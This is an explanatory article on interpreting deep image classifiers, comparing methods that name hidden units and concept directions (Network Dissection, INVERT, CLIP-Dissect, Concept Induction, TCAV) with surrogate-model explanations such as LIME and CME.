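# Reading a Deep Classifier's Internal Concepts as Human Categories, Without a Surrogate Model

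## What does it mean to read a classifier's concepts without a surrogate?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "kitchen" or "ski resort". A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps whose settings are learned from examples. For each photograph, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, none of which has a name. For about a decade, researchers have tried to name them using categories people already use, such as "snow", "wheel" and "striped". Some researchers study the network itself. Others train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers as the network, and then explain the surrogate. Both approaches can produce the same explanation, such as "ski resort, because of the snow", but the evidence for it differs.

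### From pixels to a class

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16, a standard design for image networks, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A photograph of a ski resort, for example, enters the network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each. These numbers then pass through sixteen layers, thirteen convolutional and three fully connected. Each layer computes new numbers from those it receives from the stage before.

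A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small pattern of weights. The network slides each filter across the previous layer's output. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the results, and sets any negative total to zero. This gives each filter a map of the photograph, with high numbers where its pattern is present. A unit is one filter together with its map (engineers call it a channel) or, in a fully connected layer, a single neuron that produces a single number. Each number a unit produces is called an activation. The last convolutional layer of this network has 512 units, so each position in the photograph has 512 activations. The fully connected layers turn these into 365 scores, one for each kind of scene, and the classifier's answer is the scene with the highest score.

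The training photographs had labels for scenes but not for objects, yet the four units in that last convolutional layer that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues found this using a probing dataset, which is a set of labelled inputs run through a finished classifier to see what its units respond to. Theirs consisted of photographs held back from training and marked for 1,825 concepts. A concept is a category that people can recognise and name, and here the concepts included objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. A human label is the name that a person gives to an image or to a region of it. Because drawing so many regions by hand is slow, Bau and colleagues used a second network, trained to outline named things, to mark the photographs, so their labels reflect human judgement only indirectly.

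A concept may also spread over several units. Suppose that snow raises the activations a₁ and a₂, and that clouds raise a₂ and a₃. Then a weighted sum such as

a₁ + a₂ − a₃

may follow snow more closely than any one of the three. A list of weights like this, with one weight for each unit in the layer (most of them perhaps zero), is a direction. The word comes from geometry: if the layer's 512 activations are the coordinates of a point, the weights pick out a direction in that space, and the sum measures how far along it the point lies. The network's own last step has this form. As Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write it out, each class score is, up to a constant, the final activations measured along a learned direction for that class.

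Reading a classifier's concepts directly means finding units or directions in the trained network whose activations track a concept across the probing dataset, and naming them after that concept. This leaves the network unchanged. The search may fail because training rewards correct answers regardless of whether the intermediate steps match human concepts, and because some units respond to several unrelated things. According to *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, the concepts in intermediate layers rarely match features that people can interpret.

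### Explaining a simpler model instead

That difficulty once looked like a reason to give up on interpreting hidden units. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) observed that one can tell what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and what effect a unit in the last one has, but that both are obscure for the units in between. The effect of any one unit also depends on all the others in its layer. They instead trained a decision tree, which sorts an input through a short series of branching choices, partly on the network's predictions. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network was right 99.21% of the time, a tree trained only on the true labels 94.45%, and the tree that also learned from the network 96.76%. Frosst and Hinton acknowledged that their tree mimics the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". That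 difference does no harm when the tree replaces the network, as they proposed, but it is a problem when someone offers the tree as an explanation of the network.

A surrogate of this kind covers all inputs at once. The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain a single prediction. For an image, LIME works as follows.

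1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are present, counting copies close to the original more heavily.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

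In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 for a photograph of an acoustic guitar, and the method highlighted patches showing the fretboard. The method needs no access to the network's layers, but it can explain a prediction only in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no choice of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

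*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general way to build a surrogate, which is to pick the simple model g that disagrees least with the original model h, subject to a penalty on complexity. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree. A surrogate with high fidelity can still misrepresent how the original works, as Rudin (2018) shows with an example from criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate that does use race can match the predictions well. A judge who reads the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the original model bases its predictions on race.

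The error can also run in the opposite direction. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because it can use proxies for the features the original uses. They built a bail classifier that relied on race and gender, and a surrogate for it that used neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when shown the surrogate than when shown the classifier's actual rules.

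Both cases depend on correlations in the data at hand. A surrogate that agreed with the original on every possible input would have to depend on the same input variables, and some methods do enforce that stricter standard. But two programs can compute the same function by different steps, so even complete agreement would not show whether anything inside the network corresponds to a step in the surrogate. People who ask about internal concepts want to know whether there is such a correspondence.

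More recent measurements support this, with some qualifications. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ready-made language models, none built to imitate another, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its shifts after deletions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts. The gap narrowed when the questions were separated by their true answer, and it reversed where both models were right, so part of the 72% arises because both models were good at the task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict a quantity and found surrogates that matched a network's outputs closely but lost its advantage over simpler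 models. Several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

People still use surrogates partly because they often can't access a model's internals. Surrogates can also use human concepts as inputs. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *InterVLS*, trained linear surrogates on named things in the image, so that a user could see how much "television stand" counts towards "tv monitor" in the surrogate, though that weight is not part of the classifier itself.

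### A method that does both

Concept-based model extraction (CME) illustrates the difference between reading a network and building a surrogate, because it does one in each of its two stages. To read the network, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, use a small number of inputs with concept labels to train simple models that predict each concept from the activations of each layer, and keep the layer that works best. They then train a surrogate, either a decision tree or a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), to predict the class that the network chose from the predicted concepts.

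Kazhdan and colleagues tested CME on small pictures of geometric shapes. When a network was trained only to name the shape, its activations made shape easy to predict but not the irrelevant properties, which is a finding about the network itself. The extracted model also agreed with the network on every test picture. On a second task, which combined shape with size, agreement was 99.3%. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, agreement fell to 74%. Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that the bird network must use information outside the list of concepts. That may be true, but CME's first stage also made at least four concept errors on a quarter of the test images, and such errors would lower agreement even if the network used only the listed concepts.

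In the bird experiment, Kazhdan and colleagues also compared the network with a separate model that others had trained to solve the same task through concepts, without trying to imitate the network. This model agreed with the network on 77.5% of images, at least as often as the surrogate did. Two models that are both fairly good at a task will agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right.

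A method that starts from a network's activations can still end up explaining a surrogate. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, Liu and Arık (2020) grouped the activations of four layers into fifteen clusters each and predicted the class from the clusters. Some clusters were easy to recognise, such as horses' bodies facing one way. The clustered model gave the same answer as the network on 92% of test images in a ten-class task, but on only 61% in a twenty-class task. For about four in ten images in the twenty-class task, an explanation drawn from the clusters would therefore have been about an answer the network did not give.

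### Heatmaps, bottleneck models and probes

A heatmap colours each pixel by its influence on the class score. It describes the original network, and many kinds need no surrogate, but the viewer has to name the concept. Rudin shows heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog, and the two look essentially the same. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing which patches mattered, 12 of 27 people mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. The highlighted patches helped people find the flaw, but the classifier also predicted "wolf" for any light background at the bottom of the picture, and the patches cannot show whether "snow" or "pale ground" is the better name for the concept.

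A concept bottleneck model is built to predict a list of human concepts first and to compute the class from those alone, so its concepts have names from the start. Anyone can read such a model, but it is no longer the deployed one, as Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. Bottleneck models also used to be noticeably less accurate. In the bird experiment, the bottleneck model named the species correctly 75.7% of the time, against 82.7% for the ordinary network. That difference has mostly disappeared. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) converted an existing image network into a bottleneck model that averaged 86.97% over eleven tasks, against 87.38% for an ordinary classifier on the same network. Someone free to replace a classifier may well prefer a bottleneck model. It tells us less about a classifier already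 in use, because the conversion discards whatever part of the activations the concepts fail to capture.

Linear probes are easier to confuse with surrogates, because a probe is also a simple model trained after the network. Unlike a surrogate, it takes one layer's activations as input and is trained to predict a human label. If the network mistakes a ski resort for a glacier, a good surrogate repeats the mistake, but a good probe for snow still detects snow. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers because they measure the model at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, another standard image network, their probes for the image's class misclassified 99% of images from the raw pixels and 31% from the last layer they measured.

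A successful probe shows that a simple model can extract the information from a layer. It is weak evidence that training put the information there, and no evidence that later layers use it. When Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network with random weights on handwritten digits, the error still dropped from 8% to 2% across its layers.

### Three questions about a named concept

Calling a unit in the scene classifier "snow" raises three separate questions. The first is whether the network represents snow at all, in the sense that some unit or direction reliably separates pictures with snow from pictures without it. The second is whether "snow" is the right name for this unit, which might respond just as strongly to clouds and white walls. The third is whether the classifier's decision depends on the unit.

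Only intervening in the network tests that last point directly. Bau and colleagues set the output of the four units for snow, mountains, houses and trees to zero and changed nothing else. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Other checks still need a surrogate, though in a more limited role. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the only way to test whether a set of concepts accounts for the output is to use a simple model that computes the output from them.

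The directions that matter most to a classifier need not be the ones that are easiest to name. Akash and colleagues compared their own method, which finds directions with names, with an earlier method, FACE, whose directions have none. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, removing the most important directions damaged the predictions slightly more with FACE (a score of 0.939) than with their method (0.902).

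## How is a hidden unit matched to a human label?

Calling a unit in the scene classifier "snow" requires a rule for deciding when a unit matches a label. Most such rules derive from the one in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Under that rule, the unit's strongest activations are outlined on each photograph, and the unit is matched to the human label whose own outlines overlap most with them.

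### Network Dissection, step by step

The probing dataset is called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It merges five earlier collections of images, and its labels cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped labels with fewer than ten images. They say they scored each unit on 1,197 labels, though their table of categories adds up to 1,376.

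For a single unit, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and keep the unit's activation map for each.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all the images, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new positions by interpolation, because a late layer's map is much coarser than the photograph.
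4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Compare the mask with each label by intersection over union (IoU), adding up the pixels over the whole dataset:

   IoU = pixels in both the mask and the label ÷ pixels in either

6. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a "detector" if that IoU is above 0.04.

For each label, step 5 uses only images that have at least one label from the same category. Otherwise a "striped" unit would score lower for responding to stripes in photographs whose textures nobody had labelled.

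### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, a label covers 1,500, and they share 100. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. The unit passes, although the shared pixels make up only 10% of its mask and about 7% of the label.

The overlap is still well above chance. If those 1,000 pixels are the top 0.5%, the dataset has 200,000 pixels, and 1,000 pixels scattered at random would share only seven or eight with the label. The name "snow detector" is therefore informative, but it doesn't mean that snow is present wherever the unit is highly active, because nine in ten of those pixels show no snow.

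The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low partly because the size of the mask is fixed. A mask that fills 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely inside a label that fills 10% has an IoU of only 0.05. If the label fills more than 12.5%, no mask of that size can reach 0.04, however closely the unit follows the concept. Both figures assume the unit is about equally active in all the images compared. A score of 0.05 could therefore be close to the best possible for a large label such as "sky" but poor for a small one such as "lamp".

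Units often score higher than 0.04, but their scores are still not high. Among the examples on Bau and colleagues' project page, scores for "train" units range from 0.058 in a VGG-16 to 0.293 in a ResNet-152. If a mask and a label region are the same size, an IoU of 0.293 means that about 45% of each overlaps the other. A good score also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. One "airplane" unit scored 0.144 but also responded to white ellipsoids, and human annotators wrote "horizontal lines" for a unit that the algorithm had matched to "crosswalk".

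Bau and colleagues chose the 0.04 threshold to count detectors and compare networks, and they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. Some of the counts are also what one would expect. For example, a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, which never receives colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. These results support using the rule to compare whole networks, but they give much less support to the label assigned to any particular unit.

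### Combining labels into formulas

Sometimes the right name for a unit is a combination of labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the mask and the IoU score but searched for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their search scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with every other label, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some rise was inevitable because the longer search includes all the shorter formulas, but the longer formulas also corrected some names. One unit had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, enough to pass the 0.04 rule. The ten-label formula included pitches, courts and baseball grounds, excluded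 football fields, and scored 0.17, showing that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% described something coherent and that the other 31% belonged to polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things. Some of the coherent formulas look like nonsense at first. For one unit, the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and a person had to look at the images to see that the three share vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

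The same study included a network that takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here the concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. One unit responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, a crude cue for contradiction. In this network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. So a unit that is easy to name may have learned a bad shortcut.

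Keeping only ten formulas at each step can miss the best one, because its first label may score poorly alone. Checking every formula is impractical. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) estimate that it would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. They instead separate pixels that have exactly one label from pixels that have several. When a formula gains another label, they can calculate the effect on the single-label pixels exactly, so only the effect on the others is uncertain. This gives an upper limit on the score that any extension of a formula could reach, and the search can skip every extension whose limit is below the best score so far. Where labels overlap, between 10% and 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available.

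### Ranking whole images

Outlining objects by hand is slow, and a unit in a fully connected layer has no map to compare with an outline. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems with INVERT, a method that requires only a label for whether each image contains the concept. INVERT reduces the unit's map to one number per image, usually the average, and compares every image that contains the concept with every image that doesn't. The score, known as AUC, is the share of these pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated concept about 0.5. INVERT also searches for formulas, as Mu and Andreas do.

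A high AUC can overstate how well a unit matches a rare concept. For one unit in a network trained on ImageNet, the best formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. The formula applies to 150 of 50,000 images (0.3%). At that AUC, an image of one of these vehicles still ranks, on average, below 4% of the images without them, or about 2,000. Bykov and colleagues let the user require a broader formula. One such formula for the same unit, covering public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, applied to 1.6% of the images and had an AUC of 0.82.

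Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the units correctly, and Network Dissection about 19%. The test was hard for Network Dissection because these units produce no maps and the only outlines available were rectangles drawn around objects. In two networks that do produce maps, INVERT scored 98.8% to Network Dissection's 95.1% in one, and the methods tied in the other.

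INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the unit ranked images with the concept no differently from images without it. The p-value makes a label look more secure than it is, because the search chose the label as the best of 1,473 candidates on the same images.

### Activations below the peak

CLIP-Dissect replaces human labels with scores from CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. CLIP scores every candidate word against every probing image, and each unit receives the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used 20,000 common English words as candidates in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*.

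The standard version of CLIP-Dissect considers only the 100 images that activate a unit most, which leaves out most of the unit's effect on the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's performance changed on each ImageNet validation image. The 100 images that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images for 31%. The same criticism applies to Network Dissection, which uses only the top 0.5% of activations.

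Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on any image:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet) + …

Here P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog, taken either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method fits weights for all the candidate concepts at once while pushing most of the weights to zero. It then builds a short list from the concepts with the largest weights, stopping at ten or when another concept adds too little. A linear probe does the reverse, predicting a concept from the units. In one example, a unit's highest activations came from skiing and snowmobiles and its lower ones from dog-like animals, but Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect found only the snow.

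The weighted sums, which combine up to ten names, fit better than single names, but still not well. For units near the end of the ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 with SigLIP, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's performance on each image. Their method scored 0.07 on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant average activation scores 0, so even the weighted sums miss most of what a typical unit contributes.

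### Concept Induction: testing a name on new images

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues treat a unit's name as a hypothesis that can be refuted with new images. They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as "bathroom", "highway" and "skyscraper", and studied a fully connected layer of 64 units. They generated the hypotheses with Concept Induction, a technique from formal logic for finding a description that fits one set of examples but not another.

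1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and note each unit's peak activation.
2. For each unit, collect the photographs that reach at least 80% of the peak (the positives) and those at 20% or less (the negatives). Ignore the rest.
3. Link each photograph to an ontology, here a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. The links run through the names of the objects that people have marked in the photograph, so a photograph with a marked door belongs to the class "door".
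4. Search for the class, or combination of classes, with the highest coverage. Coverage is the number of positives that the description fits plus the number of negatives that it does not fit, divided by the number of positives and negatives together.
5. Search Google Images for the resulting label. Run 80% of the images found through the network, and call the label confirmed if at least 80% of them activate the unit.
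6. On the remaining 20%, use a Mann-Whitney test to compare the unit's activations with those for images of other labels. The test ranks all the activations and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain.

Unit 1, for example, had a peak activation of 10.90, so its positives were photographs with an activation of 8.72 or above and its negatives were those at 2.18 or below. The search returned "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The label was confirmed because 165 of 186 new crosswalk images (88.7%) activated the unit, compared with 28.9% of the images for other labels.

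Twenty of the 64 units had confirmed labels, or 20 of 50 excluding the units that never responded to any photograph. Nineteen of the 20 also passed the Mann-Whitney test at the 5% level. The exception was the "building" unit, which responded to 81% of the building images but also to 73% of the others.

High coverage was a poor predictor of which labels would pass the check on new images. "Paper towels" combined with "jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images activated the unit. Coverage counts the negatives a label correctly excludes, and negatives can greatly outnumber positives. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, a label that fits no photograph would score 1,000/1,005, or 0.995. The check on new images is therefore essential.

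That check is lenient because it ignores how often other images activate the unit. The label "lid" with "soap dispenser" passed with 99% of its own images activating the unit, although 79% of the other images did too. Several names can therefore pass for the same unit. In their 2024 follow-up, Dalal and colleagues applied the same check to labels from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, a language model that received the names of the objects in the positive and negative photographs. The table gives the labels for three units. The first percentage is the share of the label's own images that activated the unit, and the second is the share of images for that method's other labels that did.

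| Unit | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk: 89%, 29% | restaurants: 32%, 34% | street scene: 92%, 30% |
| 43 | central reservation: 96%, 85% | highways: 100%, 62% | outdoor urban scene: 91%, 58% |
| 49 | footboard and chain: 89%, 67% | bedroom: 96%, 56% | bedroom: 96%, 36% |

All three names for unit 43 passed both the 80% rule and the Mann-Whitney test. The second percentage also depends on which other labels are in the comparison. "Bedroom" gets 56% in one column and 36% in the next for the same unit.

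Overall, the check confirmed labels for 20 units with Concept Induction, 8 with CLIP-Dissect and 27 with GPT-4. Dalal and colleagues prefer to count distinct labels, which gives 19, 5 and 14, and conclude that Concept Induction did best. Their preference has some merit, because many of the GPT-4 labels, such as "bathroom" and "kitchen", are classes the network was trained to output. "Crosswalk" is more informative about how the network might recognise a street. But a more specific label is better only if it is also correct, and for unit 49 "bedroom" looks like a better label than "footboard and chain".

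The published figures are also inconsistent. Both studies define "activates" as reaching at least 80% of the peak, a threshold of 8.72 for unit 1. They report that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images in the Mann-Whitney test did so, but that the mean activation over all 47 was 4.17. If 43 images had reached 8.72, the mean would be at least about 8. The studies seem to have counted any activation above zero, because in the table for Concept Induction, the median activation for the comparison images is zero whenever fewer than half of them "activate" the unit, and above zero whenever more than half do. If so, a confirmed label means only that at least 80% of its images produced some response. The Mann-Whitney results are safer evidence because they do not depend on the threshold.

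*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with a different collection of photographs, SUN2012, and a different network, InceptionV3. Of 64 units, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of those passed the Mann-Whitney test. The original study had 20 confirmed labels, of which 19 passed, so the paper's comparison of 32 with 19 sets labels counted before the test against labels counted after it. The method carries over to a second network, but because the photographs and the network both changed, we cannot tell which of them raised the rate. Six of the 32 labels were "snowy mountain" and two were "skyscraper", both among the ten classes the network was trained to recognise. "Crosswalk" appeared again, and its unit was activated by 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of other images. For "fence" the figures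 were 99% and 78%.

### Concepts missing from the list

A method that chooses from a fixed list can't return a concept that isn't on it. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit matching a concept missing from the Broden dataset will score badly, even if people would recognise the concept at once. A wrong name with a good score is worse, because the user doesn't get the warning that a low score provides.

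INVERT first labelled one unit of an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images watermarked with random text, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit also has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so a reader relying on the original label would have missed that watermarks help the network recognise cardboard boxes.

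The wrong probing dataset can have a similar effect. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) probed a bird species classifier with ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes included in Broden. Some of the classifier's units matched "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above 0.04, but neither object is relevant to telling birds apart.

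Concept Induction uses an ontology of two million classes, but each photograph is linked to it only through the objects that people have marked in the photograph. The search can therefore return only those objects and the broader classes above them. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their units may instead be responding to lines, round shapes, contrast or colour.

La Rosa and Gilpin let the user type in any list of concepts. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can outline things from a written description, then marks those concepts in the probing images. The search for formulas is much as before, except that it covers five ranges of activation, from lowest to highest, instead of only the top 0.5%. For the bird classifier, they could therefore use bird photographs and concepts such as species, colours and body parts without anyone drawing outlines. Users can also add concepts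 that were missing. One unit in a scene classifier had a formula about brand names, although it seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K does not label. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and the IoU rose. They point out that a bad suggestion does little harm, since the search keeps a concept only if it improves the score.

The drawback is that a second network's mistakes can end up in the names. On scene photographs that already had human outlines, La Rosa and Gilpin compared the formulas based on those outlines with the formulas based on the network's. In the lowest range of activations, 86% of the labels were the same, but in the highest range, which most other methods rely on, only 56% were. Some differences were errors, such as vertical tanks labelled as arcade machines. More often the two labels were related words, such as "CD player"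 and "video player", or neither source included a word for the pattern that the images shared.

In the highest range, the segmentation model's outlines gave a slightly higher average IoU than the human ones (0.079 against 0.070). This does not show that the model's outlines are more accurate, because the score measures how well the unit agrees with the segmentation model, and two networks trained on similar photographs may make the same errors.

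An open vocabulary also helps only if somebody thinks of the right word. Bykov and colleagues knew to try Chinese watermarks because earlier research had found that ImageNet classifiers respond to them. La Rosa and Gilpin note that segmentation models still handle visual patterns poorly, so some concepts can't be matched to a unit even when the user can name them.

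## How is a chosen concept looked for across a whole layer?

A user who already has a concept in mind has to start from that concept rather than from individual units. Someone checking a zebra classifier, for example, may want to know whether it relies on stripes, which it could do even if no single unit responds to them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept by supplying example images. A linear probe then finds a direction for the concept in one layer, and the network's own derivatives indicate whether moving along that direction would raise a class's score. The method uses no surrogate model, but its results depend on how well the direction represents the concept.

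### Fitting the direction

Kim and colleagues call the direction a concept activation vector (CAV). They find it as follows.

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Thirty images per concept were enough in one experiment.
2. Run both sets through the network and record every activation in one layer.
3. Fit a linear probe that separates the two sets. The probe gives each activation a weight, and its boundary is where the weighted sum equals a fixed value.
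4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary (the "normal"), pointing towards the concept images. This is just the probe's list of weights, usually scaled to length 1.

A simpler formula needs no probe:

CAV = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the result a Pattern-CAV. Suppose a layer has two units, whose mean activations are (3, 1) for striped images and (1, 1) for the others. Only the first unit's mean is higher for striped images, so the difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1.

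A probe fitted to the same images may give a different direction. Suppose both units' activations also rise and fall together with the photograph's brightness. The first unit is then an unreliable sign of stripes, because a bright photograph without stripes can activate it as much as a dark one with them. Subtracting the second unit's activation cancels the effect of brightness, so a₁ − a₂ averages 2 for striped images and 0 for the others. Fitting the probe will therefore give weights close to (1, −1), even though stripes have no effect on the second unit. These weights detect the concept best, while the difference in means describes how the activations change when the concept appears.

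Pahde and colleagues tested which formula comes closer to that change by making pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp. They treated the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, on three image collections, the difference in means was closer to the true direction, but the probe separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because the true direction is also a difference between activations. Pahde and colleagues still recommend an ordinary probe for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

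Neither formula removes features that regularly appear with the concept. If most of the striped animals stand on grass and the random images show little grass, both directions will partly represent grass.

### From a direction to a score

The next step, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures how a class score responds to the direction. For one image x, the sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the class score changes as the layer's activations move slightly along the CAV. Mathematicians call this a directional derivative:

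S(x) = (gradient of the class score at x) · CAV

The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each activation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The TCAV score for a class is then a share of its images:

TCAV = images of the class with S(x) > 0 ÷ all images of the class

With the CAV (1, 0), an image whose gradient is (0.5, 0.7) has a sensitivity of 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.5. If four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Moving towards "striped" nearly always raises the "zebra" score when the TCAV score is near 1, nearly always lowers it when the TCAV score is near 0, and has no consistent effect when the TCAV score is around 0.5.

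The choice of formula for the CAV can reverse the result. If the probe's weights, (1, −1), are used as the CAV, the first photograph's sensitivity is proportional to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the photograph now counts against the concept.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on computer-generated birds. Each of ten classes was defined by one part, such as a wing or a beak, and all other parts were random, so an accurate classifier had to use the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. In a VGG-16 and an EfficientNet-B0, the difference in means gave the maximum distance of 0.5, while ordinary probes gave smaller distances. In a ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance, although the directions did not pick out the bird's parts well.

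A TCAV score far from 0.5 can be weak evidence. At the network's last step, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is the same for every image. All the sensitivities then have the same sign, so the TCAV score is almost certain to be 0 or 1, whatever the direction represents. A similar effect may explain the ResNet18 result, because there is little more than averaging between its last convolutional layer and that step. The measure also counts a score of 0 as a full success, even though it would mean that the defining part lowers the score of its own class.

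### Testing against chance

A CAV trained on two sets of random images also has a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. A t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold because they test more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", and the test correctly rejected the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors.

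The test requires a consistent effect but not a large one. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, a mean of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes easily. The test also doesn't establish what the direction represents, so a "striped" CAV that actually tracked grass would pass as long as it did so in every run.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and found the same in experiments on images, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because the score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign however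 precise the CAV becomes. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores.

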